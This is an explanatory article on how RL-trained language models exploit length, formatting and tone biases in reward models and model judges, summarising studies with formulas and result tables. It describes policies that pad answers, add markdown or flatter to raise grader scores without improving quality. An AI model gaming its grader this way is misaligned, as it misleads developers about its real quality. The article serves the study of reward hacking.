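# Length, formatting and style exploitation in reinforcement learning against model judges

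## What is a model trained on when another model grades its answers?

Developers train chat assistants partly by reinforcement learning. The language model writes an answer, a grader scores it, and an algorithm adjusts the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. A short program can do the grading when a question has a checkable answer, as in arithmetic or programming. No such program exists for essays or medical advice, and people are too slow and expensive to grade every answer during training, so developers often use a second language model as the grader. Style exploitation occurs when the first model's scores rise because its answers have become longer, more heavily formatted or more confident in tone, while their quality stays the same or falls.

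The policy is the model being trained. The proxy reward is the score that training increases, called a proxy because it stands in for a quality the designers want but cannot measure directly.

### The training loop

The standard recipe dates from 2022, when OpenAI used it to turn GPT-3, a model built to continue text, into one that followed instructions. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes three stages. In the first, supervised fine-tuning (SFT), contractors wrote good answers to about 13,000 prompts, and the model learned to imitate them one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. The resulting SFT model already answers questions in roughly the right manner. But Lambert (2025) points out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that imitation teaches a model to reproduce particular text and gives it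 no information about which of two whole answers is better, or which kinds of answer to avoid.

Preference data supplies that comparison. The contractors ranked between four and nine answers to each of about 33,000 prompts. Each ranking breaks up into pairs (six for four answers, thirty-six for nine), with one answer in each pair marked as preferred. The contractors agreed with one another about 73% of the time, so more than a quarter of the judgments depend on who is judging, even before any model is involved.

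A reward model learns to predict these choices. Ouyang and colleagues took an SFT model, removed its last layer, and trained it to read a prompt with an answer and put out a single number. The Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons, connects the numbers to the choices. If the reward model gives answers $y_1$ and $y_2$ to prompt $x$ the scores $r(x,y_1)$ and $r(x,y_2)$, the probability that a rater prefers the first is

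$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big),$$

where $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Only the difference between the scores matters. Equal scores mean an even chance, a lead of one point means a 73% chance, and a lead of two points 88%. Training adjusts the reward model to make the quantity $-\log \sigma(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r))$ small on average, with $y_c$ the answer that the rater chose and $y_r$ the one the rater rejected.

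This formula doesn't include the reason for a choice. Suppose that raters tend to pick the longer of two answers, perhaps because it contains more or looks thorough. Length then helps predict their choices, and a reward model that gives credit for length may fit the data better than one that ignores it. The fit is loose in any case. In a cross-validation test by Ouyang and colleagues, reward models predicted about 72% of the choices of the raters they had learned from and about 70% of other raters' choices.

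Reinforcement learning is the last stage, and it needs prompts but no human labels (OpenAI used about 31,000). The policy, which starts as a copy of the SFT model, writes an answer to a prompt, the reward model scores it, and the algorithm shifts the policy's parameters in proportion to the score. Formally, training looks for the policy $\pi$ that maximizes

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big).$$

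The left-hand term is the average score of the policy's own answers. The other is the KL penalty, based on the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution has moved from another. It penalizes the policy for giving high probability to text that the starting model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ gives low probability, and the constant $\beta$ sets the penalty's strength. Ouyang and colleagues added the penalty to stop the policy from exploiting the reward model's errors. It does so only crudely, because it penalizes a move toward sounder reasoning as much as an equally improbable move toward bullet points.

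The reward model gives one score for the whole answer, so the training algorithm can't separate the effect of the third paragraph from the effect of the bold type. Many recent training runs use GRPO (group relative policy optimization), which samples several answers to the same prompt and reinforces those that score above the group's average. A reward model that overscores every answer by the same amount therefore does no harm. Overscoring does harm when it varies between answers to the same prompt, because GRPO uses only the differences between their scores.

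### A judge in place of the reward model

A reward model has to be trained on preference data before it can grade answers. A model judge doesn't need that step because it is a general language model with written instructions to compare or score answers. Its score can serve directly as the reward in training. Lambert reprints an early judging prompt written for MT-Bench, a test of chat models. The prompt includes the instruction "Do not allow the length of the responses to influence your evaluation," but it also lists depth and "level of detail" among the things the judge should consider. Adding detail makes an answer longer, so the judge has to work out how much of a long answer is detail and how much is only length.

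Lambert's rule of thumb for choosing between human and model ratings is that human ratings have high noise and low bias, while model ratings have low noise and high bias. People often disagree about which of two answers is better, but their errors vary, whereas a single model tends to repeat the same error. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, a survey by Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), adds that training on a model's ratings optimizes the policy for that model's approximation of human values, including its blind spots and linguistic habits.

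Developers increasingly give the judge a rubric to make its standards explicit. Shan and Shao (2026), in *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, define a rubric as a structured set of criteria for performance across several dimensions. Many rubrics are written for a single prompt. Lambert reproduces one for a request that a museum curator might make, for five obscure ancient artifacts to exhibit. Five of its ten criteria are hard rules, such as a requirement that the answer include exactly five artifacts, each from a different culture and period. The other five are broader principles, and several concern form. Under these, the answer should be well organized, consistent in style and format, and free of unnecessary detail. Using a rubric therefore does not remove style from the grade, and may well make it an explicit criterion.

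The judge decides for each criterion whether the answer meets it, and a formula turns the verdicts into a reward. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a version that covers faults as well as merits. Let criterion $k$ have the weight $w_k$, positive for a merit and negative for a fault, and let $g_k$ be 1 if the judge finds that the criterion describes the answer and 0 if not. The reward is

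$$R = \frac{\sum_{w_k>0} w_k\, g_k \;+\; \sum_{w_k<0} |w_k|\,(1-g_k)}{\sum_k |w_k|}.$$

If a rubric lists two merits with weights 5 and 3 and a fault with weight −2, an answer that has the first merit, lacks the second and avoids the fault earns $(5+0+2)/10 = 0.7$. The score always lies between 0 and 1, which puts prompts with long and short rubrics on the same scale.

This arithmetic can be inspected, but not every system uses it. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) compares the weighted sum, which it calls explicit aggregation, with implicit aggregation, in which the judge sees all the criteria at once and returns one overall score. The implicit method avoids tuning weights but hides how much each criterion counted. Even with explicit weights, a criterion's actual influence can differ from its assigned weight. Some systems replace the yes-or-no verdict with a continuous score, computed from the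 probabilities the judge assigns to its possible outputs. *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (2026) shows that with such scores, a judge can correctly distinguish met criteria from unmet ones and still separate them by a wide margin on one criterion and a narrow margin on another. The policy then gains more reward for meeting the first criterion than the second, even when their weights are equal.

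### Quality, bias and noise

All these graders hand the policy a single number per answer. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, model a judge's score $J$ as a sum of three parts:

$$J(x,y) = r_{\mathrm{true}}(x,y) + B(y) + \epsilon.$$

Here $r_{\mathrm{true}}$ is the answer's real quality, $B$ is the combined effect of the judge's biases, and $\epsilon$ is noise. The original notation also includes the rubric. Noise matters least over a long run because errors in random directions tend to cancel out across thousands of answers. Bias does not cancel out, because it favors the same features every time.

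Two of the biases that make up $B$ are named often in the literature. Length bias is a grader's tendency to score an answer higher for being longer, and format bias is the same tendency for headings, lists, bold type or emojis, in both cases with the content unchanged. The definitions hold content fixed because a longer answer can be better. Whatever a longer answer really adds belongs to $r_{\mathrm{true}}$, and only the credit beyond that belongs to $B$. The two are hard to separate in practice because nobody observes $r_{\mathrm{true}}$. The sum of $r_{\mathrm{true}}$ and $B$ is also a model of how judges behave, and it may fail if, for example, a judge rewards formatting only in answers that are already good.

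Wang, Hao and colleagues define reward hacking as a period of training in which the average of $B$ rises while the average of $r_{\mathrm{true}}$ stays flat or falls. Style exploitation is the special case in which the rising part of $B$ comes from form. A narrower formal definition, which Wang, Tian and colleagues cite from earlier work, requires quality to fall, so it excludes a policy that pads its answers without lowering their quality. Neither definition covers a run in which quality and padding rise together, although part of the gain in score is spurious there too.

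Suppose a policy can answer a question in two ways. The short answer is correct and complete, with a quality of 7.0 and a bias of 0.2. The padded answer makes the same point under three headings, with an introduction and a closing summary that bury it slightly, and has a quality of 6.6 and a bias of 0.9. Leaving noise aside, the grader gives the short answer 7.2 and the padded answer 7.5, even though the padded answer is worse. If these are the only two answers in a GRPO group, the average score is 7.35, and the update makes the padded answer more likely and the short one less likely.

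The grader in this example is fairly good. It puts most of its weight on quality, and it would score the short answer above any padded one with a quality below 6.3. Style exploitation only requires the gap in bias between two answers to be larger than the gap in quality, and the gap in quality between two competent answers to the same question is often small.

### A fixed bias and a drifting policy

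Suppose the policy in this example writes the padded answer 20% of the time when training starts and 90% of the time when it ends.

| Average over the policy's answers (invented figures) | Start | End |
|---|---|---|
| Grader's score | 7.26 | 7.47 |
| Quality | 6.92 | 6.64 |
| Bias | 0.34 | 0.83 |

The drift is a change in how often the policy produces the kind of answer that the grader overrates. The grader itself has not changed, and it would give each of the two answers the same score as before, bias included.

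Grader bias and policy drift call for different measurements. To estimate a grader's bias, a researcher can take one answer, write a longer or more decorated version with the same content, and have the grader score both. This requires no training, and the result holds as long as the grader stays the same. Drift is a change in the policy, so detecting it requires comparing the policy's answers from one stage of training to the next to see whether they are getting better. The grader's scores can't show this, because the 0.21 rise in the example would look the same if the answers had really improved by that much with no change in bias. Scoring the answers again with the same grader would reduce the noise but not the bias.

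For that reason, careful studies add a judgment that plays no part in the reward. Ouyang and colleagues had people rate their finished models, including a separate group of raters who had produced none of the training data. Their main measure was the win rate, the share of comparisons in which a rater preferred one model's answer to another's. In a 2022 experiment described by Lambert, Bai and colleagues split a set of preference data in half and trained a reward model on each half. They trained the policy against one reward model, and after about 150,000 training samples its gains on that model stopped carrying over to the other. Lambert calls the wider pattern over-optimization, in which optimizing the proxy first improves the true objective and then makes it worse. His examples include verbose, confident-sounding answers that score well without being more helpful. Later studies often use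 a reference judge, a stronger or separate model that checks the policy but never trains it. Wang, Hao and colleagues add a known bias to an ordinary judge's score so that they can track the score with and without it.

An outside check can only expose errors that it does not share with the grader. The two reward models in the split-data experiment learned from the same pool of ratings. If the raters preferred long answers, both models could have learned that preference and given higher scores to a policy that padded its answers. A reference judge from another company may likewise have learned to reward the same headings and lists. When Wang, Hao and colleagues call their clean judge "unbiased", they mean only that they have added no bias of their own to it.

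## Which lengths, formats and tones do graders prefer?

If a feature is more common in the chosen answers of a preference dataset than in the rejected ones, the people or models who chose may have favored it. *From Lists to Emojis* (Zhang, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) made this comparison for seven features: length, bold type, lists, exclamation marks, emojis, links and an affirmative tone.

### Counting features in preference data

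The study used four public datasets, and in all of them the chosen answers were longer on average. One comes from Chatbot Arena, a website where users put a question to two unnamed models and vote for the better answer. GPT-4 was the judge in two others. AlpacaEval is a benchmark of 805 prompts in which GPT-4 compares a model's answers with a fixed set of GPT-4 answers, and the dataset covers 258 models. For UltraFeedback, GPT-4 gave each answer separate scores for instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness, and the answer with the higher average counted as preferred. The fourth dataset, RLHFlow, combines several open collections.

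| Dataset | Who chose | Pairs | Words, chosen | Words, rejected | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | Users | 49,865 | 192 | 160 | 20% |
| AlpacaEval | GPT-4 | 169,927 | 325 | 239 | 36% |
| UltraFeedback | GPT-4, on four criteria | 61,135 | 198 | 175 | 13% |
| RLHFlow | Mixed | 700,000 | 167 | 140 | 19% |

Users and GPT-4 also agreed on most of the other features. Both preferred answers with bold type, lists, exclamation marks or an affirmative tone, and GPT-4's preference was usually stronger. Only GPT-4 favored emojis and links. The preferences were weakest in UltraFeedback. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to UltraFeedback's four criteria, which have little to do with format.

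These counts do not establish a bias, because the content of the answers was not held fixed. In AlpacaEval, each pair has one answer from GPT-4 and one from any of 258 models, some of them much weaker. If the weaker models also write shorter answers, a grader that judges only accuracy will still pick the longer answer most of the time. Similarly, an answer with a list may win because it covers more points. The comparison between users and GPT-4 is also confounded, because they chose between different answers to different questions.

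### Same content, different form

A better test gives the grader two versions of the same answer. Zhang and colleagues generated answers with seven open models, picked those with a given feature, and removed the feature to make a second version. They built 200 pairs for each feature except length. A grader with no preference should pick the version with the feature about half the time, counting a tie as half a win. The table gives the percentages for four of the seven graders they tested.

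| Grader | Bold | Lists | Emojis | Exclamation marks | Links | Affirmative tone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo, a model judge | 89.5 | 75.8 | 86.8 | 80.5 | 87.3 | 88.8 |
| Skywork-Critic, a model judge | 99.3 | 88.8 | 97.3 | 77.8 | 75.0 | 85.0 |
| FsfairX, a reward model | 95.5 | 68.5 | 15.0 | 28.5 | 64.5 | 59.5 |
| ArmoRM, a reward model | 98.0 | 50.5 | 55.0 | 34.5 | 27.0 | 28.5 |

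Six of the seven graders favored bold type. The exception was a score that the researchers derived from the output probabilities of Zephyr, a chat model, which favored bold only 37.5% of the time. The graders disagreed far more about emojis. Skywork-Critic nearly always chose the version with emojis, while FsfairX chose the version without them 85% of the time. "Format bias" therefore covers several preferences that vary between graders. ArmoRM, which rates several qualities of an answer separately, had almost no preference about lists but a very strong one for bold. The researchers also give examples in which bold type led GPT-4 to prefer the answer with worse content, though they do not measure how often this happens.

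Deleting a feature can damage an answer in other ways. A link may be the most useful thing in the answer, and a list without its markers can read like a string of fragments, so graders may be partly right to prefer the intact version. Having a language model write the version without the feature avoids the fragments, but the model tends to make other changes, such as smoothing the grammar, and a grader might respond to those.

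*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) dealt with this by rewriting each answer twice. A language model first rewrote a GPT-4o answer to add more of the target feature, for example by putting the same points in a numbered list, and then rewrote that version to remove the feature. The graders compared only the two rewrites, so both should carry the marks of rewriting. The study covered five features (length, list structure, jargon, flattery of the user, and vagueness), with 100 questions for each. The graders were four reward models and three model judges: Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Three people also compared each pair, and their majority choice was the human verdict.

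The graders preferred the structured version in 89.5% of the pairs and the longer version in 60.1%. The higher figure does not by itself make structure the more serious bias, because people chose the structured version about as often as the reward models did. The reward models went against the human majority on only about 15% of the structure pairs, the lowest rate for any feature. If readers really find a list easier to use, a preference for lists is partly a response to quality, and that part belongs to $r_{\mathrm{true}}$. The preference for length was weaker, but people shared it less. Length was also one of the two features on which the three model judges differed most from human verdicts.

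The other was vagueness, by which Bharadwaj and colleagues mean making many broad claims instead of a few specific ones. The reward models disagreed with people on more than half of the vagueness pairs and more than half of the jargon pairs. The model judges chose the more flattering version in roughly 75 to 85% of cases, while people chose it in about 50%. All these percentages come from 100 pairs per feature and from short English questions, so small differences between them mean little.

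### Where the preference comes from

Bharadwaj and colleagues looked for the source of the preference in 2,500 pairs from the Skywork collection, on which all four of their reward models had trained. When only one answer in a pair had list formatting, that answer was preferred 65.5% of the time. The figure for jargon was 54.4%.

A preference of this size in the training data can become nearly a rule in the reward model. Suppose a reward model learned from the structured-versus-unstructured pairs and used structure as its only feature. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, it would best fit a 65.5% choice rate by scoring structured answers $\ln(0.655/0.345) \approx 0.64$ points higher. When two answers differed only in structure, the structured one would then score higher every time. Real reward models use many features and are noisier, but this arithmetic helps explain how a two-to-one preference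 in the data could lead graders to choose structure in nearly nine out of ten rewritten pairs. Such percentages measure how often a feature raises the score, but they don't show by how much.

In the rewritten pairs, the five features correlated positively with the reward models' choices (+0.36 on average) and slightly negatively with people's choices (−0.12). Bharadwaj and colleagues suggest that the reward models learned strong preferences from small imbalances in the data.

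In an earlier study, *Loose lips sink ships*, Shen, Zheng and colleagues (2023) found the same kind of dependence on length. They used a reward model trained on Anthropic's helpful-and-harmless preference data to score 4,000 answers from an SFT model, and the scores rose strongly with length. In their account, the reward model uses length as a shortcut instead of learning what makes an answer helpful.

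Shen and colleagues assume that annotators prefer longer answers but do not measure this preference. One plausible reason for it is that checking every claim in a long answer takes time, and a hurried rater may skip it. A careful rater may also choose the longer answer after finding more useful material in it, and average lengths can't distinguish the two cases.

Format preferences can enter the data through model labelers as well as human raters. When GPT-4 supplies the labels, a reward model can learn its preference for emojis and links even if no person shares it. The results for FsfairX are consistent with reward models learning the preferences in their data. In Zhang and colleagues' test, it favored every feature except emojis and exclamation marks, and this pattern matched the imbalances in its RLHFlow training data.

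Zhang and colleagues also tested how little biased data it takes to bias a reward model. They made a training set without bold type or lists from UltraFeedback, and used it to train a reward model based on Llama 3 8B. Then they repeated the training with a small number of added pairs in which only the preferred answer had one of these features. The table shows how often the resulting reward models chose the version with that feature.

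| Added pairs, as a share of the data | Bold version chosen | List version chosen |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.5% | 51.0% |
| 0.14% | 61.0% | 71.5% |
| 0.35% | 66.0% | 74.0% |
| 0.70% | 88.0% | 77.5% |

The source dataset had 71,600 pairs, so 0.7% is at most about 500 pairs and 0.14% at most about 100. Few developers would notice so small an addition. However, the experiment's conditions made the injected feature easier to learn. The two answers in each added pair had the same content, so only the feature could explain the label, and no examples in the rest of the data contradicted it. Ordinary preference data includes many rejected answers with lists, which should weaken the learned preference.

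The reward model trained without added pairs still chose the bold version 57.5% of the time, even though its preference data contained no bold type. A slight preference for bold may have come from the underlying language model, but with 200 test pairs, 57.5% is only about two standard errors above an even split.

### Judges of 2025 and 2026

Most of the graders described so far date from 2024 or early 2025. Newer tests suggest that the preference for length is now much weaker in strong model judges, and that the newest ones penalize padding.

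In the widest comparison, *Toward robust LLM-based judges*, Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested 18 graders. They took pairs of answers in which people had preferred one, had a model lengthen the rejected answer and shorten the preferred one, and kept the pairs in which a second model confirmed that the preferred answer was still better. They then measured the share of each grader's originally correct verdicts that became wrong. This share was 66.0% for GPT-3.5 Turbo, one of the oldest judges in the test. Among models from 2025, it was 30.5% for o4-mini, 22.5% for DeepSeek-R1, 11.2% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 41.2% for the small Qwen3-8B. For the seven reward models, it ranged from 12.5% to 38.2%.

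*Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) found that some model judges from 2024 and 2025 favored longer answers and others did not. Each judge compared 50 pairs in which one answer was an expansion of the other, about 2.8 times as long. Its score was the share of verdicts for the longer answer minus the share for the shorter. Llama 3.3 70B (+0.44), Gemini 2.5 Pro (+0.40) and Gemini 2.5 Flash (+0.24) favored the longer answers, while GPT-4o (−0.04) and Claude Sonnet 4 (−0.12) did not. Claude's score is a net difference of six pairs, too few to show a real preference for brevity. In another 25 pairs, the shorter answer was a cut-off copy of the longer one, and every judge chose the complete answer at least 88% of the time. The Llama and Gemini models could therefore recognize missing content, but they still gave credit for extra words.

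*Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff, 2026) has the first results for judges from late 2026. It used 500 mathematics and science questions, each with two correct answers, one clearer and more coherent than the other. GPT-4 Turbo padded one answer with on-topic but redundant sentences. The table shows the change, in percentage points, in how often each judge chose the padded answer.

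| Judge | Padding on the worse answer | Padding on the better answer |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | +13 | +9 |
| GPT-4o (May 2024 version) | +2 | −4 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | −4 | −19 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | −1 | −12 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | −2 | −11 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | −1 | −10 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | −1 | −18 |

GPT-3.5 Turbo rewarded padding in both better and worse answers, while all five judges from 2026 penalized it. Padding the better answer reduced how often these judges chose it by 10 to 19 points. Padding the worse answer had only a small effect because they seldom chose that answer anyway.

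Many older benchmarks lengthen only the worse answer, as Zhou and colleagues did, so a judge biased against length gets the same low error rate as a judge with no length bias. Lukassen and colleagues recommend adding the tested feature to each answer in turn.

Their own result is fairly narrow in scope, because the padding was pure repetition and the questions had definite answers. In open-ended writing, extra length usually adds some new material of doubtful value, which a judge may score more favorably. The prompt also told every judge to ignore length, but GPT-3.5 Turbo rewarded padding anyway, so the instruction alone does not explain the difference between old and new judges.

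The preference for formatting has lasted longer. When Zhou and colleagues added attractive formatting to the worse answer and removed it from the better one, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's verdict changed from right to wrong in 22.1% of cases, twice its rate for length. The rates for reward models ranged from 20.4% to 50.2%. Soumik compared plain prose with the same content in markdown, the simple markup that chat programs display as headings, lists and bold type. On his scale, where 0 means no preference, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored +0.76, Gemini 2.5 Flash +0.72, Claude Sonnet 4 +0.68 and Llama 3.3 70B +0.40. GPT-4o was nearly neutral at +0.10, whereas GPT-4 Turbo had strongly favored both bold type and lists in the 2024 test.

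Whether this preference is a bias depends on what readers want. Two people judged 30 of Soumik's pairs and chose the markdown version 57% of the time on average, while four of his judges chose it in 73 to 97% of the same pairs. That gap is at least 16 points, whereas Bharadwaj and colleagues found hardly any gap between people and reward models over lists. Soumik's human sample is very small, and the two studies varied different things, since markdown also includes headings and bold type. Readers may like a list for parallel points but find full headings excessive in a short explanation. Lukassen and colleagues did not vary formatting, so their results do not show whether the judges of late 2026 still favor it.

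Tone can help or hurt an answer. GPT-4 Turbo favored exclamation marks and an affirmative manner, but strong emotion counts heavily against an answer. Lukassen and colleagues used versions of 150 answer pairs in which GPT-4 Turbo had rewritten one answer to sound cheerful, sad, angry or fearful. When the better answer had the emotional tone, the 2026 judges chose it 55 to 77 points less often, and the older GPT-4o chose it 61 points less often. Part of this drop may be justified, because emotional wording can make a solution harder to follow. One angry rewrite of an arithmetic solution opens with "Seriously? Do I have to spell it out for you?", and a solution in that style is probably less clear. Confident wording had a milder effect in tests by Zhou and colleagues, overturning 6 to 12% of the correct verdicts of the stronger general-purpose judges.

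Nearly all these tests count changed verdicts, but a grader's score can change without changing the verdict. Lukassen and colleagues observed this in typed decision models, a new kind of grader that returns a probability for each answer instead of text. With one of them, Perplexity Decider, padding the better answer changed only 2 verdicts in 100 beyond chance, yet it lowered that answer's probability by 0.06 on average. Such a shift doesn't matter to someone who only wants to know which answer won, but it changes the reward when a policy is trained on the probability.

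## How much of the early gain from reinforcement learning was extra length?

Researchers noticed early on that reinforcement learning made answers longer. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) used it to train models to summarize Reddit posts, and people preferred their summaries to those from models with only supervised training. At 6.7 billion parameters, differences in length explained about a third of that preference. Several later papers reported similar growth in length but mostly treated it as a side effect. In *A Long Way To Go*, Singhal, Goyal and colleagues (2023) measured the effect of length directly and found that longer answers accounted for most of the gain in reward on two of three tasks.

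### Three tasks

The three tasks used preference data from different sources. In WebGPT, human raters compared answers to open-ended factual questions. In Stack, the preferred answer to a technical question was the one with more upvotes on Stack Exchange. In RLCD, a language model wrote both replies in each conversation, one of them from a prompt that asked for an unhelpful reply.

| Task | Preference pairs | Average tokens before training | Average tokens after |
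|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 19,600 | 100 | 230 |
| Stack | 100,000 | 203 | 257 |
| RLCD | 40,000 | 59 | 94 |

For each task, Singhal and colleagues trained a reward model and a policy, both based on Meta's LLaMA 7B. They trained the policy with proximal policy optimization (PPO), which OpenAI had also used for its instruction-following models. They tested the policies on 500 held-out prompts per task and cut off answers at about 256 tokens. After training, the average length of the Stack answers was at that limit, so nearly all of them must have reached it, and they would probably have grown longer without it.

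Some of the extra text was padding. Before reinforcement learning, the WebGPT model answered a question about why adults don't roll out of bed with one sentence about muscle memory. Afterward it wrote seven sentences, which covered medical conditions and medication and concluded that staying in bed is mostly about choice and comfort. But when asked which of four mixtures a magnet can separate, the SFT model chose paper and plastic cups, while the policy trained with reinforcement learning correctly chose iron and aluminum nails and then discussed the other options at length.

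### Comparing answers of equal length

The average reward can rise because the policy writes better-scoring answers of the same length, or because it writes more of the long answers that the reward model scored highly all along. To separate these effects, Singhal and colleagues sorted the answers from before and after training into buckets 20 tokens wide. Answers in the same bucket have nearly the same length, so a difference in their average reward before and after training must come mainly from something else. The researchers averaged these differences, giving more weight to buckets with more answers:

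$$\text{non-length gain} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{n}\left(\bar r_b^{\,\text{after}} - \bar r_b^{\,\text{before}}\right).$$

Here $n_b$ is the number of answers in bucket $b$ from both models together, $n$ is the total number of answers, and $\bar r_b$ is the average reward in the bucket. Dividing the result by the total gain in reward gives the share of the gain not due to length.

Suppose 80% of an SFT model's answers fall in a short bucket, with an average reward of 0, and 20% fall in a longer bucket, with an average of 0.4. After reinforcement learning, only 20% of the answers are short, and the average reward in each bucket is 0.1 higher. The overall average rises from 0.08 to 0.42, a gain of 0.34. Only 0.10 of this gain, or 29%, comes from higher rewards within each length bucket. The other 0.24 comes from the shift to longer answers.

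| Task | Total gain in reward | Non-length gain | Share not due to length | Same share, stronger KL penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 0.82 | 0.02 | 2.0% | 15.1% |
| Stack | 0.89 | 0.48 | 53.4% | 56.5% |
| RLCD | 0.94 | 0.25 | 27.2% | 19.1% |

The 2.0% for WebGPT is not very reliable, because answers grew so much that few buckets held answers from both models, which the comparison requires. Singhal and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis on a policy with a stronger KL penalty, whose answers stayed closer in length to the SFT model's. The share rose to 15.1%, so length still accounted for most of the gain. The Stack figure has the opposite problem, because answers to those questions were already close to the token limit before training and the policy had little room to gain reward through length.

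The later *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization* (2025) avoids the need for overlapping buckets. It standardizes reward and length for each prompt, fits a straight line to reward against length, and subtracts the reward that the line predicts. This uses every answer but assumes that each extra token changes the reward by the same amount.

Both methods count the effects of anything that correlates with length as effects of length itself. If longer answers contain more useful facts, for example, the reward for those facts counts as a length effect. *RATE* (2024), which estimates a feature's effect by comparing rewritten versions of answers, found that length affected reward models much less than a simple comparison of long and short answers suggested. The table therefore shows that reward on WebGPT barely rose among answers of the same length, but not that 98% of the gain was spurious.

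### Rewarding nothing but length

Singhal and colleagues then replaced the reward model with a formula that ignores everything except the number of tokens:

$$R^*(y) = 1 - \left|\frac{\mathrm{len}(y)}{L} - 1\right|.$$

The reward is 1 when an answer has exactly the target length $L$ and falls steadily as the answer gets shorter or longer. The target was 156 tokens for WebGPT, 120 for RLCD and 250 for Stack (the first version of the paper gives 200 for Stack). With the WebGPT target, a 100-token answer earns 0.64, whether or not it is true. Training still included the KL penalty.

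They compared the resulting policies with the SFT model using a panel of 12 model judges from *AlpacaFarm* (Dubois, Li and colleagues, 2023), a framework for simulating human feedback. The judges, which run on GPT-4 and two older OpenAI models, are meant to imitate human raters. The table gives each method's win rate against the SFT model and the average length of its answers in tokens.

| Method | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
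|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training with the reward model | 58% (230) | 58% (257) | 63% (94) |
| Length-only reward | 56% (118) | 59% (252) | 64% (98) |
| Length-only reward, no KL penalty | 53% (167) | 58% (248) | 51% (163) |
| Longest of eight SFT answers | 48% (141) | 57% (249) | 52% (117) |

With 500 comparisons, a win rate has a standard error of about 2 points, so the length-only policies did as well against the SFT model as the ordinary ones. In direct comparisons with the ordinary policies, the length-only policies did slightly worse, winning 48% on WebGPT, 43% on Stack and 48% on RLCD, according to the first version of Singhal and colleagues' paper. Only the Stack result is clearly below half. Stack also had the largest non-length gain, so the policy there probably did learn something besides length from the reward model.

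The judges may simply favor long answers. Dubois and colleagues found that their panel of judges chose the longer answer 64% of the time, close to the 62% for human raters. That similarity suits a simulator of human ratings, but it makes the panel a poor check on length. The panel also agreed only modestly with people on individual pairs, matching the majority of three human raters 65% of the time, about as often as another human rater did.

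A gain on the panel may not be a gain with people. Dubois and colleagues trained a policy on preferences from a noisy version of their panel. The panel gave this policy a 47% win rate against an older OpenAI model, up from 37% for the SFT model. Human judges gave the policy 43% and the SFT model 44%. Singhal and colleagues did not train on the panel's preferences, so their policies had less opportunity to exploit its errors, but they ran no human evaluation that could settle whether their gains would hold with people.

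The longest-of-eight test partly answers the objection. The researchers sampled eight answers from the SFT model and kept the longest. If the judges had responded only to length, these answers would have beaten the shorter ones from the length-only policy, but on WebGPT and RLCD they did much worse. The length-only policy trained without a KL penalty also wrote longer answers than the one trained with it, and won less often. Singhal and colleagues suggest that the KL penalty discouraged repetitive filler, because the SFT model would seldom have written it, and so pushed the policy to lengthen its answers with description instead. The longest of eight samples may also often stray from the subject.

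On Stack, this test can't distinguish between the explanations. All four methods produced answers of about 250 tokens and won 57 to 59% of comparisons, so a judge that simply preferred longer answers could have given the same results.

Training with a reward based only on length achieved about the same win rate over the SFT model as the 58% achieved with the reward model. This undermines the common inference that such a win rate shows the policy has learned what people value. The length-only run doesn't show whether the longer answers were better, though some probably were, since the SFT models often wrote very short answers.

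### Attempts to stop the growth during training

If length had been an accident of the training algorithm, adjusting the algorithm might have removed it. Singhal and colleagues tried four changes. They tripled the strength of the KL penalty, from 0.04 to 0.12. They rescaled the rewards using a running mean and standard deviation. They replaced answers above a length threshold with other answers from the same batch, so that the policy could not learn from the long ones. Finally, they added a length penalty,

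$$r'(x,y) = r(x,y) + s\left(1 - \frac{\mathrm{len}(y)}{N}\right),$$

where $s$ is a running standard deviation of the reward and $N$ is roughly the SFT model's average length. An answer of length $N$ keeps its reward, and one twice as long loses a full standard deviation. The table shows win rates against the ordinary policy, so 50% means no loss.

| Change | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
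| Stronger KL penalty | 45% (120) | 45% (250) | 43% (97) |
| Rescaled rewards | 49% (128) | 46% (249) | 41% (82) |
| Long answers replaced | 48% (127) | Failed | Failed |
| Length penalty | Failed | Failed | 44% (72) |
| No reinforcement learning (SFT model) | 42% (100) | 42% (203) | 37% (59) |

On two of the three tasks, training with the length penalty did not converge because the reward never rose. Variants that applied the penalty only above a threshold had similar trouble. Singhal and colleagues read these failures as further evidence that much of what the policy had been learning was length. But a penalty this blunt might also fail for other reasons, so the result does not show that the better-designed penalties of later work would fail.

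The WebGPT results are some of the strongest evidence of style exploitation in the study. With rescaled rewards, answers averaged 128 tokens instead of 230, and the judges chose them about as often as the ordinary policy's answers, but the original reward model scored them 0.30 lower. Ordinary training had therefore added about 100 tokens per answer that raised the reward model's score without measurably changing the judges' preferences, even though the judges, if anything, favored longer answers.

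None of the changes brought answers back to the SFT model's length, and all of them lowered the reward. On RLCD, the stronger KL penalty even produced slightly longer answers than ordinary training. The balance between length and other sources of reward stayed much the same, which suggested that the reward model was the cause.

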